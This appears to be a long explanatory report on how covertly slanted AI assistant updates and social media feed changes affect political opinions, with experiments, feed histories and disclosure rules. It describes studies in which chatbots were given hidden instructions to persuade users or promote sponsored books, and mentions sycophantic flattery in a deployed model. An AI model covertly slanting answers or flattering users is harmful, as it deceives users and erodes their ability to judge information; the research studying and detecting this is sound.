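Shopping experiments can measure real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book. Of those who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote these books and 40.7% with one instructed to do so subtly. However, most participants later traded their book for a dollar, and people probably give up a preference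 for an unfamiliar novel more easily than a political view.

### Why open persuasion may have larger effects

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured open persuasion, in which a chatbot spends a whole conversation trying to change someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, covered political issues, and a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* covered candidates.

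Hackenburg's team found that long conversations packed with information worked best. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) quotes the team as saying it was unclear how far people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

In an experiment on open persuasion, the chatbot always discusses the subject with a participant who has agreed to do so, and it can answer each objection. When an assistant's everyday answers are slightly slanted, the subject may never come up. If it does, the slant may amount to one sentence in a reply about something else.

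Everyday assistants do have some advantages as persuaders. People know and may trust them, and they may remember earlier conversations and can return to a subject for months. A hidden slant also gives people less reason to be on guard. So it was hard to predict whether the survey experiments made the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

### Eight weeks with a hidden slant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared hidden and open persuasion in a field experiment similar to those run on social media feeds. They built a ChatGPT-like assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

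One group used an assistant with a hidden instruction in its system prompt to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The assistant was to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, after which the people in one of them each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

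| | Eight weeks of hidden slant | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The effect was small partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Only a third of the first group had seen a mention in the first five weeks, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention.

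The rarity of the subject doesn't explain everything. The instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those people:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Conversations with hidden arguments contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no further.

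The main experiment tested an assistant that slips a subject into other conversations. A slanted update might instead change the assistant's answers when people ask about the subject, and a pilot study on the same platform came closer to testing this. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either gave a balanced account or, on hidden instructions, argued that social media is good for mental health. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect in the main experiment. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, but the result suggests that a hidden slant can have a moderate effect on people who raise the subject.

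### How many people noticed

The experiments asked about bias in different ways, so the results below are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Slanted tool | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing assistant | 10% of those who shared its view, and 30% of those who did not, said its suggestions were unbalanced |
| Fisher and colleagues | Partisan chatbot | 54% said it was likely or definitely biased |
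| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot promoting books | 22.3% noticed bias |
| Salvi and colleagues | The same, with instructions to be subtle | 14.6% noticed bias |
| Velez and colleagues | Assistant with a hidden slant | Rated 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the ordinary assistant |
| Velez and colleagues | Openly persuasive chatbot | Rated 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot on a neutral subject |

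The 54% in Fisher's experiment may be high because the slant was strong. Asking people whether a model was biased could also have made them suspicious. The researchers did not check for false alarms by looking at the answers of people who used the neutral chatbot. If many of those people also called it biased, the 54% would be much weaker evidence that people notice slant.

In Jakesch's experiment, people who already shared the assistant's view were a third as likely to notice that it was unbalanced. Even among those who disagreed with it, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most complaints about a slanted update would therefore come from one side of a dispute, and a company could easily dismiss them as partisan.

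Hiding a slant also makes it less effective. When Salvi's team told the chatbot to be subtle, the share of people who noticed bias fell by about a third, and so did the share who chose a sponsored book. A provider that wanted to change many minds quickly would have to accept a higher risk of discovery.

Velez's experiment shows that a group's average ratings can reveal a slant that individual users hardly notice. Participants encountered the subject of basic income only about twice each on average in eight weeks, yet they rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. These differences were barely statistically significant, but the effect on ratings of bias was more than three times as large as the effect on opinions about basic income. A company could look for the same pattern by regularly asking random samples of users whether its assistant seems biased, though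 it would need a group still using the old version for comparison.

In all these studies, the researchers asked participants about bias, whereas users of a real assistant have to notice it without being asked, think it worth mentioning and find someone who will listen. But the participants worked alone, while users of a popular assistant can compare screenshots, as they did with GPT-4o.

### What protected people

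In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views. Some first read a short notice saying that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, and trust in AI generally did not fall significantly.

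Other warnings failed. In the second of Williams-Ceci's experiments, telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions. In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label together lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that a warning helps when people can recognise an argument and discount it. In a political conversation, the chatbot's claims are separate from the user's own thoughts. A suggested phrase can become part of the user's own essay, and a book recommendation is useful even to someone who knows about the sponsor. The experiments also used different warnings, and nobody has tested all of them on the same tool. A slight slant in an everyday answer probably resembles the writing suggestions more than a debate, so the 48%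 figure is likely too optimistic for such answers.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested messages on four policy subjects and found that telling people only that an AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive. Users of an assistant already know that an AI writes its messages.

Evidence is mixed on whether noticing a slant protects people from it. In Fisher's experiment, participants who recognised the slant were swayed about as much as those who did not. But the experiment had too few participants to rule out some protection, and people who notice bias may differ from others in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they think is politically biased.

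Knowing more about AI protected people only weakly, if at all, from being swayed. Among Fisher's participants, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted their opinions less on the conservative topics, but most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference. Trust in AI may matter more. In Xu's experiment, people who trusted AI were more influenced on several measures, and Orchinik and Rand cite a finding by Lin's team that people who distrust AI shift their opinions less when talking with it.

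Strong prior views did not reliably protect people from the slant. Fisher's participants moved towards the views of chatbots from the opposing side, partly because they had more room to move than people who already agreed. In Velez's experiment, the hidden slant had about the same effect whether people's views on basic income were strong or weak. But Xu's summaries of benefits had less effect on people who knew the issue.

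Most of these experiments used topics on which few people have firm opinions. Velez's team chose basic income for that reason and expects smaller effects on more polarised issues. Williams-Ceci's results on the death penalty and fracking give some reason for caution about that prediction, although a single writing session is weak evidence of how people will vote.

### How long the effects lasted

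Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes. The best evidence on how long any change in opinion lasts comes from the social media pilot on Velez's platform, where the researchers removed the slanted instructions and kept asking the same questions.

| Time since the first survey | Remaining shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| During the pilot | 0.17 |
| Three weeks | 0.10 |
| Five to eight weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 |
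| About nine weeks | 0.03, not statistically significant |

The effect on people's impressions of what scientists think faded more slowly. For eight weeks, people who had used the slanted assistant remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Someone may return to an earlier opinion and still misremember what experts think.

Nobody knows how long the effect of the basic income instruction lasted. Velez's team cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear sign of the effect building up, which counts against the idea that small exposures add up steadily. But those surveys asked only one question about basic income and could have missed a slow rise.

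Telling people about the slant afterwards may undo little of its influence. When Salvi's team revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points. If a provider withdraws a slanted update and then tells its users, the notice may not restore their earlier views.

### From small effects to whole populations

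Suppose 100 million people ask an assistant about a ballot question, and an update moves 0.5% of them from one side to the other:

100,000,000 × 0.005 = 500,000 people

If an update led 1 in every 200 of 100 million voters to switch sides, the gap between the sides would change by a million votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That would be enough to reverse a majority of 50.4 million to 49.6 million.

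An effect of half a percentage point is hard to confirm. Both that value and zero lie well inside the confidence interval for the effect of Velez's hidden slant. At that experiment's precision, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift would require about 150,000 participants, nearly 60 times as many as completed Velez's final survey.

The sum also starts with people who ask about the issue, and they are only some of an assistant's users. Figures from Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, put elections and voting at about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Suppose a person has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has that chance of being about an election:

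1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.34

About a third of users would raise the subject at least once. The real share is probably lower, because some people talk about politics often and others never do. Velez's data show this clustering. The assistant's mentions of basic income reached 60% of the group, but would have reached almost 90% if they had been spread randomly across conversations. Any one ballot question would also come up less often than elections in general.

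Fading reduces the number further. In the pilot, about 16% of the original effect remained after nine weeks, although the estimate is imprecise. Applying both reductions to an assistant with 100 million users gives:

100,000,000 × 0.34 × 0.005 × 0.16 ≈ 27,000 people

That is about a twentieth of the original 500,000. This estimate assumes the slant ends nine weeks before the vote. If the update stays in place, people keep encountering the slant and less of the effect fades, so 170,000 would be a better estimate.

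The 0.5% may be too high if it comes from a typical experiment. Participants are paid to concentrate, and they seldom hear the other side before they answer the final questions. Voters also hear from friends, news organisations, campaigns and perhaps a second chatbot. Even Velez's field experiment, which invited nearly five million voters, enrolled only 4,423, who were more politically engaged than average and more often Democrats. The team also paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

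Other differences could make the real effect larger. Velez's team used only a brief system-prompt instruction, while a company could train its model to be more persuasive, as Hackenburg's team did. A provider could also slant answers on many subjects in the same political direction, which would reach people who never ask about elections. But that would also give outside testers many more slanted answers to find.

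## Changes to the Facebook and X feeds

Years before AI assistants had a billion users, Facebook and Twitter (now X) could change overnight what a large part of the public saw. Both show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts. A chronological feed puts the newest posts from the accounts a user follows at the top. An algorithmic feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to respond to them, and may add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. When the company changes the ranking rules, every user's feed changes.

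Changes to social media feeds are the closest precedent for a slanted update to an assistant. Researchers have studied these changes on services people already used, whereas most experiments on slanted assistants relied on tools the researchers had built.

### Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 participants in the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

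Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using X's default algorithmic feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, while the rest kept their existing feed and served as comparison groups. In the table, positive numbers are shifts in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
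|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point, not significant |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points, not significant |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations, not significant |

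Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side, though their views on particular issues and events did shift. The researchers suggest that party loyalties may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. The shift in views seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

To find out how the algorithm changed the feed, the researchers had several hundred participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up about 15% of the chronological feed and about 18% of the algorithmic one. The share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The change in sources was much larger. News organisations' posts fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the algorithmic one, while political activists'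 posts rose from 22% to 27%.

X may not have intended this. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the software was selecting for popularity. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the most engaging political posts on X happened to be conservative then, and that the slant could be reversed in another country or on another platform. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Selecting for popularity can produce a political slant that no one chose, much as training on approval produced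 flattery in OpenAI's model.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the rightward shift seen when it was switched on. The switch-off comparison involved about 3,760 people, three times as many as the switch-on comparison, so a reversal as large as the original shift would probably have shown up.

The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having changed whom people followed. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These follows also changed their chronological feeds, which after seven weeks contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched the algorithm on. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

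This is good evidence that an algorithm can have a lasting effect on a feed, but the evidence about opinions is less direct. The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for any participant, and they did not survey participants again after the experiment ended. They inferred that the effects persist by combining results from people who were new to the algorithm and people who had used it before. Graham, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the new pattern of follows lasted "even after switching back to the chronological feed", but the experiment did not test that sequence.

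The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the researchers could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as how much people wanted to control what they saw. In the switch-on comparison, the data on which accounts people followed also came from only about 560 people, and the switch led just a few in every hundred to follow a conservative account. The accounts people followed may therefore explain only part of any lasting change in opinion.

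### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of large experiments with outside academics. In one, published as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a team led by Andrew Guess moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months, from 24 September to 23 December.

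According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the switch raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms. But the researchers found no significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the news or turnout. In other experiments in the series, removing reshared posts from people's feeds or cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on polarization either.

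These results conflict with the X experiment less than they seem to. Guess's team switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier's team also found no effect when they did that. Neither experiment found an effect on polarization. The effect on X appeared when Gauthier's team switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, which Guess's team did not test. That would have been difficult on Facebook by 2020, because the algorithmic feed had been the norm there for years.

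Guess and colleagues had their own explanations, including that three months may have been too short and that participants' friends still used algorithmic feeds, which could affect what those friends posted and shared. A feed experiment on a few thousand people can't reproduce what happens when everyone's feed changes at once.

In a large field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarization, and found a statistically significant effect on polarization. Graham describes a 2025 experiment that showed X users fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party. Their feelings towards political opponents shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, a change that the researchers said normally takes about three years. The null results from 2020 are therefore poor evidence that feeds can't change attitudes,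 though they suggest that going back to a chronological feed won't undo the effects of an algorithmic one.

### The emergency changes during the Meta study

In September 2024, four years after the Meta experiment began, *Science* published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) about a problem with the experiment's control group. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, and the published study had not reported them. The study therefore compared many participants with users of an emergency version of the feed.

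*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hateful or incited violence, so 70% confidence led to a 70% reduction. Another demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Facebook dropped this measure on 30 November, restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and ended it later that month. These changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment.

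Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021. The original study had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter. Suppose they caused the whole 24% drop, and so affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The usual algorithmic feed would then have had this much untrustworthy content relative to the chronological feed:

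0.591 / (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) ≈ 0.68

That is 32% less than in the chronological feed, instead of 41%. The estimate is crude because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and because a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden part of the drop. On these figures, the algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the study reported.

The researchers stood by their work and, according to Jackson, said they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also written in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group. If so, the researchers had important information about their control group that readers of the paper lacked.

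The argument has since widened to whether academics should rely on companies for data. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agreed that companies have too much power over data but denied that researchers had let an industry partner control how they coded variables. Critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

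The effect of the emergency measures on the finding about attitudes is less clear. They made the two feeds differ more than usual in untrustworthy content, and people's attitudes still didn't measurably change, which if anything strengthens the null result for that kind of content. But the measures also reduced inflammatory posts in the algorithmic feed. If such posts normally polarize people, the control group was less polarized than usual, and the experiment could have missed a benefit of leaving the algorithmic feed.

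### Facebook's change of January 2018

Facebook's decisions about its own feed reached billions of people, compared with the thousands reached by experiments. On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. The company called its aim "meaningful social interactions". Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that the change began the same day. The Benton Institute's *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018) reported that users would notice it over the next few weeks.

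Facebook did not announce how it would measure "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, described a points system. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with extra multipliers for some relationships. Without the multipliers, a post with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while one with 20 likes and ten long comments would earn 320, even if all ten comments were angry.

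Facebook staff soon saw problems with the change. In the summer of 2018, surveys showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that the most divisive posts were doing best. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. European politicians told the company that the change had altered politics "for the worse", according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021).

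Facebook was slow to respond to these findings because the change was also meant to reverse a decline in comments and other activity, and had partly done so. In spring 2020 the company reduced the weight on predicted resharing for posts about civic and health matters. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this to other posts if it would significantly reduce interaction. A Facebook vice president told the Journal that any ranking method would promote some objectionable content, and a spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

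The change may also have favoured Republicans, though nobody has proved it. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied posts by county-level parties across the United States in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*. According to Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, people shared the Democratic parties' posts about 222,000 times and the Republican parties' posts about 151,000 times in the first half of 2018. A year later, shares had risen nearly fourfold for the Democrats, to about 801,000, and elevenfold for the Republicans, to about 1.68 million.

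Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that no such jump occurred on Twitter, so a general rise in Republican enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. But the jump came in autumn 2018, months after the January announcement. Facebook may have adjusted the ranking again, or Republican parties may have been quicker to learn what the new system rewarded, as parties in Poland did. Reuning said the team could not tell what caused the jump without access to the algorithm.

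Complaints at the time did not reliably show which side, if any, the changes favored. In June 2018, senior Republicans met Facebook executives to object that its changes were hurting conservatives. They had some reason to think so, since traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart had fallen by 46% in six months, compared with 13% for BuzzFeed. But local Republican parties overtook the Democrats a few months later. A ranking change can hurt one part of a political movement and help another, so people on both sides can honestly report bias against them.

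One reported change from the same period was deliberate. In October 2020 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020), wrote that Facebook had planned to reduce political news in late 2017 and that policy executives worried about the effect on right-wing sites. Engineers then redesigned the change so that left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones lost more than planned. Facebook told Salon (2020) that it had not made changes "with the intent of impacting individual publishers". Both accounts could be true, because a change meant to balance losses between left and right need not single out any one publisher.

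The 2018 change may have made Facebook's feed more political in the long term. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the change hardly altered the volume of political posts but filtered out a large amount of non-political content from pages, which would leave politics with a larger share of the feed.

### Musk's posts after 13 July 2024

On 13 July 2024, shortly after an assassination attempt on Trump, Musk endorsed him for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared public metrics for posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts in the months before and after that date.

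| Average change after mid-July | Musk | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

The researchers tested whether something had changed on the day of the endorsement. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains that they kept a running total of how far each figure was above or below its average. A lasting rise makes that total turn sharply, and it did so at the time of the endorsement. The researchers then subtracted the increase that other accounts saw, which left Musk with about 6.4 million extra views per post.

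Another explanation is that people may have become more interested in Musk. Comparing his account with others controls for the general excitement after the shooting, but not for the attention he drew as the world's richest man endorsing a candidate. Relative to other accounts, views of Musk's posts rose by 52%, retweets by 34% and likes by 24%. This is weak evidence that X promoted his posts, because showing them to people who had not sought them out would be expected to raise views more than retweets or likes, but casual curiosity could produce the same pattern.

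The evidence for a wider partisan boost is weaker. Five Republican accounts gained more views than five Democratic ones after mid-July, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found another sign of a change in the same few days. The quality of the right-leaning news retweeted by a sample of highly connected users fell sharply, while a random sample of users showed nothing comparable. The researchers could not say whether the algorithm was responsible, but the contrast suggests that an outsider could miss a change by studying the wrong group of users.

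X did not reply to a request for comment on Graham and Andrejevic's findings. In 2023, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his own posts after one about the Super Bowl did worse than President Biden's. That makes a second boost more plausible, but it is not evidence that one occurred. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the 2024 study, said the limited data made it hard to tell an intentional change from a quirk of the algorithm.

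### How long outsiders took to find out

Outsiders needed months or years to learn about most of these changes, and they did not always learn the cause.

| Change | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign said to shift losses towards left-leaning sites | Late 2017 | October 2020 | Insiders told the Wall Street Journal |
| Ranking by "meaningful social interactions" | January 2018 | The aim immediately; the points system in September 2021 | An announcement, then leaked documents |
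| Jump in sharing of local Republican posts | Autumn 2018 | Researchers began to see it in 2020 and published in June 2022 | Public counts of shares |
| Emergency measures | Around the 2020 election | Their existence in October 2020; the problem for the Meta study in September 2024 | Press reports, a leaked memo and data from Meta |
| Rise in the reach of Musk's posts | July 2024 | 1 November 2024 | Public counts of views and responses |

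*Tech billionaire Elon Musk's social media posts have had a 'sudden boost'* (Andrejevic and Graham, 2024) was published nearly 16 weeks after the rise it describes began, and four days before the presidential election. By comparison, people recognised ChatGPT's flattery in about a day.

Readers have trouble noticing a change to their feed because everyone's feed is different, every post in it is one that somebody really wrote, and they can't see which posts are missing. Publishers noticed the 2018 change much sooner than readers did because they counted their traffic every day and lost money when it fell. For assistants, the nearest equivalent is probably a company whose products or website an assistant stops recommending. That company would have good reason to investigate, but nobody loses customers when an assistant's account of a tax plan becomes slightly less balanced.

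Publishing the code does not solve this problem by itself. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Musk's promise in March 2023 that open code would let anyone work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X published its source code that spring. Gauthier's experiment, a few months later, still needed thousands of paid participants and a browser extension to measure the slant, and the results appeared in February 2026. Ranking code shows how a system scores a post, but the effect on politics also depends on what people write and which posts they respond to.

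### How far an assistant resembles a feed

An assistant's slant is easier to test than a feed's because assistants write their answers, while feeds choose among other people's posts. Anyone can ask an assistant the same question twice, or ask it from another person's account, but nobody can check what a feed would have shown under last month's rules. However, X displays each post's view, retweet and like counts, which Graham and Andrejevic used to detect the jump. Conversations with assistants are private, and providers publish no comparable counts of which arguments the answers contain.

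Politics also comes up much more often in feeds than in conversations with assistants. In the X experiment, about half of the posts that participants saw were political. In the eight-week experiment on an assistant with a hidden slant, the target subject rarely came up. This probably helps explain why X's algorithm shifted opinions more than three times as far in seven weeks as that assistant did in eight, although the experiments covered different subjects and people. The feed results would probably exaggerate the effect of an update that slanted an assistant only when users asked about politics.

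Authorship, however, could make an assistant more persuasive than a feed. Someone who reads a post by a conservative activist can see who wrote it and discount it. When an assistant writes the same argument, it comes from the same source that helps the user with spreadsheets and recipes, often with no sign that anyone disagrees. A feed can show more posts from one side, but it can't easily rewrite the other side's case in weaker terms, as an assistant can.

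Feed changes also affect what people publish, an indirect effect that assistants have been slower to produce. When Facebook began rewarding comments, political parties and publishers changed what they wrote, so even people whose own ranking had not changed would have seen angrier posts. A change in an assistant's weights has no such immediate effect, but assistants increasingly search the web before answering, which gives anyone who wants to be quoted a reason to write whatever the search system favours. If a provider changed that system, publishers might adapt over several months, and they would need time to adapt back after a rollback.

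The distinction between feeds and assistants may not last. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Musk has said that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace X's recommendation algorithm. If the same model ranked posts and answered questions about them, a slant in its weights could affect both what people read and what Grok told them about it, so people who asked Grok about a post they doubted would not get an independent opinion.

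### Whether effects could outlast a rollback

Rolling back a model update does not itself reverse its effects on users. On X, the algorithm's influence could continue after it was turned off through the accounts people had followed. An assistant has no list of followed accounts, and in the pilot study by Velez and colleagues, the shift in opinions had mostly faded within about nine weeks. For the effect of a slant to last longer, something would have to keep renewing it.

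An assistant's memory is the most likely way for a slanted update to keep affecting answers after a rollback, though this is an inference from how assistants work, not an experimental result. For example, a slanted update might persuade someone that rent control always fails, and the assistant might save a note that this person opposes rent control. After the rollback, the restored model still receives this note as input. Since models tend to adapt their answers to a user's stated politics, it may keep supplying arguments against rent control even though its weights have no slant, and the user would take this as a sign that the assistant knows them well.

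Old conversations could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If someone returns to a chat from the week of the faulty update, the restored model reads the slanted answers as part of the conversation and may build on them. Starting a new chat would avoid this problem but not the one with saved memories.

Habits are harder for a company to reset. A user might have subscribed to a newsletter that the assistant recommended, and the subscription would work almost exactly like a followed account, except that the provider would have no record of it. People may also have become used to asking leading questions, or to checking a claim only with the assistant. Some users became so attached to GPT-4o's manner that they campaigned to get it back. Most habits take more than a few days to form, so they matter less for a fault that lasts from Friday to Tuesday than for one that lasts a year.

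A slant can also persist in the provider's own data. The provider may train its next model on ratings and conversations from the faulty period, and the slant would then affect all users, including those who joined after the rollback. Reused answers helped spread ChatGPT's goblin metaphors in a similar way.

Providers could limit some of these effects with modest effort. If each saved memory recorded which model version wrote it, a company could recheck or delete the memories written while the model was faulty. It could also leave user ratings from that period out of training. Deleting memories would annoy people, because most would be harmless facts about their diet or job. A company could instead show users the doubtful memories and let them decide which to keep. This would also tell users that something had gone wrong.

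To measure how much memory matters, researchers could give people a slanted assistant for several weeks, restore the ordinary version for everyone, and clear the saved memories of a randomly chosen half. If the slant lasted longer in the assistant's answers to the other half and in those people's opinions, memory would be the cause. Switching a feed change on and then off again in the same way would also answer the question that the X experiment left open.

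## Rules on assessing and disclosing changes to AI systems

The company that runs an AI assistant usually decides whether to tell anyone when the assistant changes. Companies publish a lot about the safety of their models, but outsiders can't confirm that what they publish describes the model people are using. Laws in the EU, the United States and China now require companies to assess or report some changes, though few of these requirements would clearly apply to a shift in an assistant's tone or political slant.

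### What companies disclose now

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall released the Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what AI companies disclose once a model is in use. One rater scored nine companies on their public documents and APIs, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Scores averaged 44.4% of the maximum and ranged from 21.6% for Meta to 62.9% for Cohere; OpenAI scored 62.2%. They cover only what outsiders can see, so a company with careful internal reviews but brief public notes would score poorly.

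Eight of the nine companies keep a public changelog, but they use it mostly for new models and prices. Only two flag changes that affect safety, such as a model refusing more requests. Of the seven that also run a chatbot, only Mistral includes the chatbot's updates in its developer changelog, and none discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

Safety documents are more thorough. Seven companies publish numerical results, and OpenAI's document on GPT-5 is forty pages long. But it gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", names that cover a series of versions, so readers can't tell which dated snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic said it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, none of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to check that its servers run the tested snapshot with the prompt and filters used in testing.

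Better checks are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that Replicate is offering the same version. Outsiders could not calculate the hash of a private model themselves, so an independent inspector would still have to check the company's servers.

Disclosure doesn't always go with openness to testing. Cohere had the highest percentage score, yet its terms of use explicitly forbid benchmarking.

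### The rules in December 2026

The EU dates below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), and the California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most advanced | The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
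| EU Code of Practice | Models from companies that have signed it | Voluntary |
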